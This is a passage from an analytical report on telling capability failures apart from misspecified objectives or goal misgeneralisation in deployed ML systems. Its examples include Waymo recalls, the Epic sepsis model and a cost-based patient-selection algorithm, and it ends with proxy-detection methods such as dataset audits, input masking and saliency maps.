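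The fact that a majority of incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 11 in the following year (invented numbers), most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by about four fifths. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the real totals as confidential. The same post quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March, but that counts citations rather than incidents, and the period includes the summer holidays.

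The later incidents matter for the diagnosis whatever their rate, because if updated cars pass school buses for other reasons, "keep out of the way of priority vehicles" explains only some of the behaviour. Even the incident that started the first investigation fits that explanation only loosely. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes a Waymo car that came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, passed in front of it near students who were getting off, and turned left around it. A car might do that to clear the bus's path, or because it had failed to register the stop signals, which would have been partly out of view from the side street.

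### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the failures to one or both of two causes: the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone.

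These causes are different kinds of failure. A car that does not recognise a construction zone has a capability failure. This seems to be what happened in Phoenix, where Waymo reports only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. A car that recognises the zone but enters it to avoid another hazard is competently following the wrong priority. Avoiding hazards is normally part of driving well, and moving into a free lane is often a good way to do it. At roadworks, however, the emptiest lane may be the closed one, so the same behaviour would take the car into the construction zone.

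Waymo could separate the two explanations for the Bay Area cars by replaying each approach in simulation with the other hazards removed. If the car still drove between the cones, it had probably failed to recognise the zone; if it stayed out, hazard avoidance would be the better explanation. The filing contains no such result. If all seven cars met the same cones on the same evening, they are also closer to one test repeated seven times than to seven independent tests.

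The fix did not help to distinguish the causes either, because Waymo changed several things at once. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and gave remote assistants more scope to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

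The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In late November, its only fix was to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall, filed at the same time, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Waymo had already updated the software to fix that problem.

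Rivers says each new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) cites a report of 3,871, the same figure as in the July filing and possibly copied from it.

The failure recurred, which is some evidence that recognition was not the whole problem, or that the June update had improved recognition only for the kinds of closure Waymo had already seen. Choosing between these explanations without the filing's account of each event would be a guess.

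### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this one event, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because of it.

The car had detected the water, which rules out the simplest kind of capability failure. It may still have been unable to measure the depth, since a camera or a laser scanner detects mainly the surface. Most water on roads is shallow, and slowing down is the right response to it. A model that had learned from ordinary drives to slow down for water would do what this car did, and a deep flood would show the difference between that rule and the intended behaviour.

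A rule written by an engineer could have the same effect. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so the engineer may have programmed the car to slow down rather than stop unless it was sure the water was impassable. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", which fits this explanation slightly better, because software that generally treated floods as puddles should also do so on slow streets. We can't answer the third diagnostic question from a single event with no description of how the software chose its response.

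As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its cars may drive. It excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. This keeps cars away from the distinguishing cases without changing what they would do in one, and it works only as well as Waymo can predict floods. The San Francisco news site SFist (2026) reported that, about two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

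These cases do not establish that the cars had learned the same wrong goal. A goal of making progress could explain why they moved off from school buses, drove on through water, tried to pass a police roadblock and did not stay stopped for an officer's signals. However, Koch and colleagues' condition excludes a goal inferred after the fact unless it predicts something new. If the cars had this goal, they should also edge forward during long red lights or at level crossings, and no such behaviour appears in these recalls. The stated causes also differ, from a courtesy rule to an unrecognised sign. A regulator could test the idea by measuring how often cars leave early from every kind of compulsory stop, but the public record contains only the stops that went wrong.

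### Failures to perceive or predict

Waymo's collisions with chains and gates are a useful contrast because driving into a chain or gate serves no sensible aim. NHTSA cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more during 2024. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributed the collisions to how the system detected the object or responded to the detection. A chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss. The most natural reading is a capability failure, whether the car overlooked the chain or wrongly predicted that it could get past. Software that Waymo released in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely, which fits that reading but would also fit a change in how the cars responded.

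The industry's two most notorious crashes also look like capability failures. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

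Uber's designers had also made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from crossings. The assumption that people cross at crossings resembles a proxy, because in most traffic it leads to nearly the same predictions as assuming that people cross where they choose. But it was an assumption about other people's behaviour that the designers had built in, and the car was not pursuing some other goal when it hit Herzberg. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited one second before responding, because Uber had designed in a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The NTSB named as the probable cause the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety management.

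In the Cruise crash, the car came closer to competently pursuing the wrong aim. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

After most collisions, pulling out of traffic is safer than blocking a lane, so "pull over" and "prevent further harm" nearly always agree. They conflict when a person is trapped under the car. In January 2024, Cruise published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian. The system was able to keep the car where it was after some kinds of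 collision, but it pulled over here because its information about this one was wrong, so the failure was in perception. If the system had detected the person under the car and pulled over anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of a wrong objective.

### What crash rates add

A fleet can have all these faults and still crash less often than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers. They used the 56.7 million miles that the cars had driven without a human at the wheel by the end of January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The second estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39%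 to 99%, because serious crashes are rare.

Waymo has since made similar claims to the press. Its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer. Rivers mentions a more recent company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

This is good evidence against the idea that a wrong objective governs most of what these cars do, but it has other limits. Waymo's employees carried out the study, and they had to adjust the human crash rates for minor crashes that people never report. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and its data end before the August 2025 release that made cars drive past school buses. The arithmetic in the RAND report shows that 56.7 million miles are far too few to compare deaths.

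Crash rates also miss most of the failures in the recalls, because those failures didn't cause crashes. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. At that rate, 12 citations in just over seven weeks work out at roughly one per 1.2 million miles. But citations per mile are a poor measure of the danger to a child stepping off a school bus, because cars rarely meet a stopped bus with its arm out. A better measure is the share of those encounters in which the car fails to wait, which can't be calculated without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. Human drivers often fail to wait too, as the five other vehicles in Austin did, so a fair comparison would also need their rate per encounter.

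### What outsiders cannot see

NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in its information request of December 2025. Its other requests suggest what the public record lacks. For each incident, NHTSA requested video, the paths the car had planned, the movements it had predicted for others, and a brief explanation of the decision that led to the violation. It also asked for every relevant test and simulation, all relevant design changes since March 2020, and the criteria for a remote assistant to send a car past a stopped bus. Together these could show whether a car had recognised the stop arm and what it had predicted the bus would do.

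The recall reports contain much less. The standard form has a space for the cause of a defect, but in all four Waymo reports discussed here it is blank or marked "not reported". The only explanation is a sentence or two by Waymo in the description of the defect. In such a sentence, "prioritizing" could accurately describe a weight set by an engineer, a preference learned from human drivers, or the result of a search through possible paths. The first would be a possible misspecified objective and the second a possible case of goal misgeneralisation. How to classify the third would depend on how the developers built the search.

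Even full answers to NHTSA's letter might not show what caused the failures. Its twelve requests do not specifically mention Waymo's training data, rewards or labels, though documents about a design change could include some of this. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the training signal for encounters with school buses was correct. Investigators also have no access to the models, so they cannot test capability directly by briefly retraining a model on the cases it got wrong.

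## What failures in hospitals show

Hospitals that run a commercial model can store its output for every patient, together with what later happened to that patient. Investigators of road failures rarely get such records. Two widely used American clinical tools had the wrong objective, which is easier to judge than it was for Waymo's cars because researchers also learned what label the developers had trained on.

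### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that holds the files of more than half of American patients. In 2018 it released a model meant to warn staff of sepsis early. The model adds up weighted items from a patient's record to produce a score, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when it passes a threshold the hospital chooses.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. In all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught, doctors gave timely antibiotics anyway. Staff would have had to investigate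 about 38 alerts to find one patient whose antibiotics were late.

According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the threshold was too low for most staff and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. Epic also made the fair point that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. But the threshold cannot explain the low AUC, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more sepsis.

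### Reading the doctors' suspicions

Doctors usually start to act on sepsis before a patient meets its formal definition. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore tested how well the model did before anyone had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which are the usual first steps. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and, for comparison, built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but not doctors' orders.

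| Scores counted | AUC, Epic model | AUC, comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Of the patients the model flagged before the first order, 5% developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert at that stage carried no information.

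A model can score well by detecting doctors' suspicions because those suspicions are usually right and usually early. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of the four orders came before the patient met the definition. A program that flagged everyone with such an order would have caught all of those cases before they met the definition, but only after a doctor had already thought of sepsis. The cases that distinguish detecting sepsis from detecting suspicion are patients with sepsis whom nobody suspects yet, who are also the patients a warning system is meant to find.

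Antibiotic orders were among the Epic model's inputs, so it could pick up doctors' suspicion directly. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data encode this suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". The AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the team counted only scores from before the blood culture, a test that doctors order when they strongly suspect infection. Antibiotic orders typically came slightly earlier than blood cultures, so the model having less time does not easily explain why the AUC fell furthest with the blood culture cutoff.

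But reliance on orders accounts for only part of the drop. The comparison model had no orders among its inputs, and its AUC still fell by 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's. Any model would perform worse early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on both Michigan studies, explains that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh says the model in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. A model that detects clinicians' suspicion of sepsis does well on that label, so this is mainly a misspecified objective. It would be goal misgeneralisation only if the label had marked sepsis correctly whether or not a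 doctor had noticed it.

### Does the model help patients anyway?

An Epic spokesperson responded to the second study by telling Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that hospitals using the model had published results showing 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. Some of the better evidence comes from a randomised evaluation in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Patients whose care teams could see the model's warnings got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

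These findings are compatible with the Michigan analysis. MetroHealth sent its warnings to pharmacists as well as to the treating staff, so a model that only repeats one doctor's suspicion could still prompt other staff to act sooner. Emergency patients may also be easier to assess than people who develop sepsis after days on a ward. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the model did not speed up antibiotic treatment.

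### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new version depends less on antibiotic orders, and Epic now recommends training it on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

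Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original at all four. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, the AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, the model typically flagged sepsis 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised it, depending on the site. This suggests that hospital records contained useful early signs that the first model had not used.

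The new label still depends on what doctors do. Under this study's criteria, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture of a body fluid and gives at least two doses of antibiotics, so someone whose sepsis nobody treats counts as not having it. The results are good evidence that the model can anticipate doctors' decisions, but they cannot show that it finds patients whom doctors would have missed altogether. The label's timing may also be wrong. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.

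False alarms remain common too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the revised model while it ran silently at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when judged hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly evaluation also found 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method makes the model look better, partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner and have less time to trigger a false alarm. Those hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients. In the four-site study, where every site had done so, the AUC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon.

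By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, by Epic's count. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

The clearest example of a misspecified objective in healthcare is a commercial program that picks patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained its inputs, predictions and training label for 49,618 patients at one academic hospital (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but the program was trained to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

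Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The reasons may include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same cost-based score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

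The system met the standard its developers had set, which was predicting cost. In the highest-scoring 5%, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both. Koch and colleagues' test, described earlier, is whether a system still scores well on its training reward while it fails, and this one did. The failure needed no distribution shift, because costs and needs already differed in the training data. A better predictor of cost would have reproduced the same gap.

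The team confirmed the cause by training three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
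| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable on the first two measures, yet the last one selects nearly twice the proportion of Black patients as the first. When the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. The fault was in the label, so this was not goal misgeneralisation, where the label would have been correct and the repair would have been to add patients for whom cost and need diverge. Adding such patients here would only have taught the model to predict their costs better.

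Developers often choose such labels because those are the ones they have. In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined ten published designs for clinical tools that use the text in patients' records, and found that three predicted something other than what the clinical goal required. One was meant to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain, but its data recorded only which treatment each patient had been referred to, not whether it worked. Another was meant to catch undiagnosed depression in people with cancer, but its training data labelled undiagnosed patients as not depressed. The third was meant to sort referrals by a hospital's official criteria, but it learned from past decisions that had not always followed them.

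All three teams discussed the problem in their papers but carried on because the data could still serve another purpose, such as saving time or showing that a new source of data improves predictions. The summaries were less careful, and the one for the back-pain tool referred to "suggesting optimal treatments". Ten papers from one narrow search are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The depression tool has the same fault as Epic's first label, since both used patients whom doctors had overlooked as examples of patients with nothing wrong.

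### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had better labels. Specialists had graded the photographs, so the labels described the disease whether or not the patient's own doctor had noticed it. Thailand was an obvious place to try the system because it had roughly 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes.

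Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. In the first six months, the system refused to grade about a fifth of the eye photographs, often because the nurses had no properly darkened room to take them in. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

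This was a capability failure brought out by the clinics' working conditions, not a case of the system pursuing some other goal. Its designers wanted it to refuse to guess from a poor image, and the remedy was better lighting or a model that could cope with worse pictures. Curated data had helped to hide the problem. An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme, but all of them were gradable, so it could not show how often clinics would produce ungradable ones.

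The system's abilities carried over when the photographs were good enough. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so no patient depended on the system alone. This is a good result for the system combined with specialist checks. It makes a hidden proxy less likely but does not rule one out in rarer kinds of patient.

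### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that a medical model can transfer comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Researchers randomly assigned the women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it, the usual method. In *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

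The project may have gone well for several reasons. The software was trained on examinations from many institutions in several countries, which makes it harder for any one hospital's habits to predict the answer. Members of the research team had also tested an earlier version on thousands of past screening images from Malmö before letting it influence anyone's care. In the trial, the software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas, but a radiologist always made the final decision.

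Screening itself probably helped too. Every woman has the same standard views taken, nearly always before anyone suspects cancer, so the images contain few of the signs of suspicion or treatment that misled the chest X-ray models in the laboratory. Cancers found between screenings also help show which ones radiologists missed. Sepsis has no equivalent check, because a case that nobody treats may never be counted.

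The trial cannot show which of these features mattered. It also does not prove that the software is free of proxies, since a radiologist could have caught the cancers it missed because of one. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm, so detecting them would not have helped patients. Even so, a randomised comparison that follows women after screening is much better evidence than an AUC calculated from archived scans.

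### Recalls of AI devices

Most AI devices reach the market with far less testing. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was errors in diagnosis or measurement. Most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation, meaning nobody had tested them on patients before authorisation.

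The lack of validation among recalled devices does not prove that testing on patients would have prevented the recalls, because other devices often lack it too. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), writing in *Nature Medicine*, found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised devices. Publicly traded companies accounted for most of the recalls in the later study, but this may be because their products are more widely used, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. The early timing of the recalls is better evidence that testing would have helped, because a trial in a few hospitals might have found a fault that appears within months.

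A recall for a diagnostic error also gives little information about its cause. A programming mistake, a poor sensor and a learned proxy could all fall into the same category, much as the word "prioritizing" in Waymo's filings could describe several different faults.

### Why hospital failures are harder to see

Failures are harder to detect in clinical models than in self-driving cars. When a Waymo car passes a school bus, there is usually video and often a witness. When a sepsis model fails to raise an alert and the patient gets worse, nobody can tell from that one case whether the model was at fault, because patients with sepsis often get worse and the doctors may have missed it too. The Michigan researchers needed tens of thousands of hospital stays to establish that the model was performing poorly. Patients whom the cost-based program ranked too low had no way of knowing that they would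 have got a nurse if it had been trained on a better label.

Outcomes can also take years to appear. The Swedish researchers had to wait for cancers to emerge between screenings before they could count what each method had missed. By then a developer may have replaced the software several times.

Some failures can remove the evidence that they happened. Suppose a low sepsis score reassures a doctor, who then decides against a blood culture and antibiotics. If the patient dies of untreated sepsis, the death will not meet the criteria researchers use to count sepsis cases, and the low score will be counted as correct. This possibility follows from the criteria, and no study has measured how often it happens.

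American hospitals have no common register of such cases. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* notes that nobody has to report centrally when faulty AI leads to a patient not receiving appropriate care. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, has an entry on Epic's model with several reports. One of them, a copy of the Becker's Hospital Review article about the revised version, describes no individual patient's case. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the original model before the first independent validation appeared in 2021, three years after the model's release.

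## Finding candidate proxies in the data and the model

Testers need a candidate proxy before they can test for a wrong objective. To check whether a model detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, for example, they have to think of chest drains and then find X-rays that show a drain or a collapsed lung but not both. Candidates can come from people who know the setting, from the training data or from the model itself.

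### Asking people who know the setting

The easiest method is to ask the people who work where the data came from. Radiographers know which patients get a portable X-ray, and test drivers know how often they approach a red light behind another car. For each feature, the team asks whether it usually accompanies the right answer in training and whether that could stop being true once the system is in use. The team can record the answers in a short table and use it to design tests.

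| Possible proxy | Intended goal | Distinguishing case | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | Brake for obstacles | Fallen tree with no sign | Delete the sign from a simulated scene and keep the obstacle |
| Lead vehicle | Stop at red lights | Red light with no car ahead | Remove the lead vehicle from a simulated approach |
| Chest drain | Detect collapsed lungs | Untreated collapsed lung | Check whether untreated patients score higher than recovered patients with drains |
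| Scanner type | Detect pneumonia | Pneumonia on an ordinary X-ray | Check whether these patients score higher than healthy patients on portable scans |
| Antibiotic order | Detect sepsis | Sepsis that nobody suspects yet | Count only scores from before the order |

People mostly name features that are visible and familiar to them. A team that downloaded its archive from the internet may also have nobody to ask how the hospital collected it.

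### Auditing the data

Developers can audit the data for proxies before training a model. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) gave a simple classifier only information that should be unrelated to disease, such as the width and height of an image file, and measured how well it predicted the diagnosis. If the AUC reached 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5, their rule was to stop and investigate before training anything else.

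An audit covered six public collections of mammograms. In one from Saudi Arabia, image dimensions alone separated suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.979, because no suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one. Even after every image was resized to the same shape, four simple measures of sharpness and contrast gave an AUC of 0.847. The two groups had probably gone through different export steps, which left traces that resizing did not remove. In a Chinese collection, knowing which of two sub-collections a patient belonged to gave an AUC of 0.775, because 51% of the labelled breasts in one and 98% in the other had cancer.

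The 0.60 threshold is a screening rule, and some results are too close to it to be conclusive. In CBIS-DDSM, an American collection, image dimensions gave an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 random splits. On the official splits, the collection's two halves scored 0.588 and 0.563, both below the threshold, and would have passed. Toufah and colleagues acknowledge that they decided to judge by the average only after seeing the results.

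A feature that predicts the label is a danger only if the model can detect it in the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both the *utility* of each recorded attribute (how strongly it tracks the label) and its *detectability* (how well a network can infer it from the input). In a collection of 25,331 skin images, the year of collection had the highest utility for predicting cancer (0.052) and was easy to detect (0.862). The patient's age had a utility of 0.035 but a detectability of only 0.112. Skin colour was moderately detectable (0.424), but its utility was zero.

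The year and the original image size were therefore the attributes most likely to become proxies. They may indicate which camera or clinic produced an image, and networks could detect them even after the researchers had resized and cropped every image. In experiments with an artificial attribute, the team estimated that relying on a feature of this strength could lower a model's AUC by about 0.2 in the worst case. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading, which can reflect what staff chose to measure rather than how ill the patient was.

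Driving teams could run the same audit on the simulator version. If most near-collisions came from one version, and a classifier could recognise that version from a single frame, the version would be a candidate proxy.

Developers can break down a trained model's results by hospital, scanner or treatment. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model did much worse within one hospital than on images pooled from two. Toufah and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model whose performance fell to chance on a test set that balanced fracture risk across patient characteristics and hospital procedures. In that study, a network could also identify the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00.

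Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their audit would have found the chest-drain problem automatically, but it could have done so only if the records showed which patients had a drain. The NIH archive did not include this information, so a radiologist had to look at the images.

### Removing part of the input

Developers can look for an unknown proxy by hiding the part of the input that a correct decision requires. If a model still classifies skin cancer with the lesion blanked out, or plans a good path with the road blanked out, something else in the input must predict the answer. The experiment in which a driving network used only the car's own motion was a test of this kind.

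Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, masked parts of 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish collection. One version hid exactly the lungs, and another hid a rectangle around them so that the mask's outline would not reveal their shape. Other versions kept only the lungs or only the rectangle. Models trained and tested on the same version had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Even with the rectangle hidden, the AUC for pneumonia was 0.74. A simple model that used the patient's year of birth, sex and X-ray view reached only 0.60, so those facts alone do not explain the result.

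By contrast, the models that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye seem to depend mainly on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, which is also what doctors use to diagnose the disease. The AUC was 0.44, no better than guessing, when a rectangle covered the disc, and 0.78 when only the disc was visible. However, the researchers also suspected a spurious correlation in this collection.

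If a model still scores well on masked images, the remaining pixels must predict the label in that dataset, but they may do so for a good medical reason. Fluid can be visible outside a mask that covers only the lungs, and most of an enlarged heart lies outside the lungs too. Sourget and colleagues also had a radiology resident read masked images to check whether signs of disease remained, but used only three images for each combination of condition and mask type.

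Training on masked images also reveals more about the data than about any particular model, because a model that sees the whole image might not use the same clues. To test an existing model, developers must mask its input without retraining it. Sourget and colleagues did this as well, and their models did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays showing only lungs. This is stronger evidence of a proxy, but part of the difference could have come from the strange appearance of isolated lungs. Tight masks can also remove useful context. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) found that tight masks lowered performance even in models trained on masked images, while looser masks brought one network's average AUC back to 0.792, compared with 0.794 for the full images.

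Even if hiding the lungs reduces the model's score to chance, the model may still rely on a proxy such as a chest drain. A drain usually lies inside the chest, so hiding the lungs may hide it along with the disease.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap showing which parts of an image contributed most to a model's score. Grad-CAM, a common method, takes the grids of features that a network computes near its final layer, weights each grid by its influence on the score and adds the weighted grids together. If the maps repeatedly highlight a hospital's metal marker, the developers have a candidate proxy. Some people also propose using maps to protect individual patients, assuming that a doctor will notice when the highlighted area is wrong.

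Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this second use in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (a long-established design for images) and a vision transformer (a newer design) on the NIH archive, then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. They examined 303,768 decisions per network, counting each possible finding on each X-ray as one decision. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported were wrong, depending on the network and site, so the test included many errors to detect.

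For 520 findings at Stanford, the team compared the hottest point of each Grad-CAM map with an area that radiologists had outlined. The point fell inside the area for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time.

To find out whether the maps could identify errors, the team calculated how strongly each one concentrated on the chest:

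> enrichment = share of the map's heat inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest occupies

An enrichment of 1 means that the heat is spread evenly. If a misplaced map were a warning of error, correct findings would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. For the convolutional network, the table gives the probability that a correct finding had higher enrichment than a wrong one, and the probability that it had higher confidence. A signal that couldn't distinguish correct findings from wrong ones would score 0.5.

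| Site | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH never improved this measure by more than 0.011 for either network at any site. In Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because findings with more concentrated maps were more likely to be right there, whereas at the NIH they had been slightly more likely to be wrong.

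There is a mathematical reason not to expect much from the maps of such a network. It averages its final features over the image and then adds them up with fixed weights. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the map therefore satisfies

> sum of the map over all positions = number of positions × (score − a constant)

The map shows how much each part of the image contributed to the score, so it isn't an independent check on that score. A confident false alarm requires a large contribution from some part of the image, and that part was usually in the chest, as it was for correct findings.

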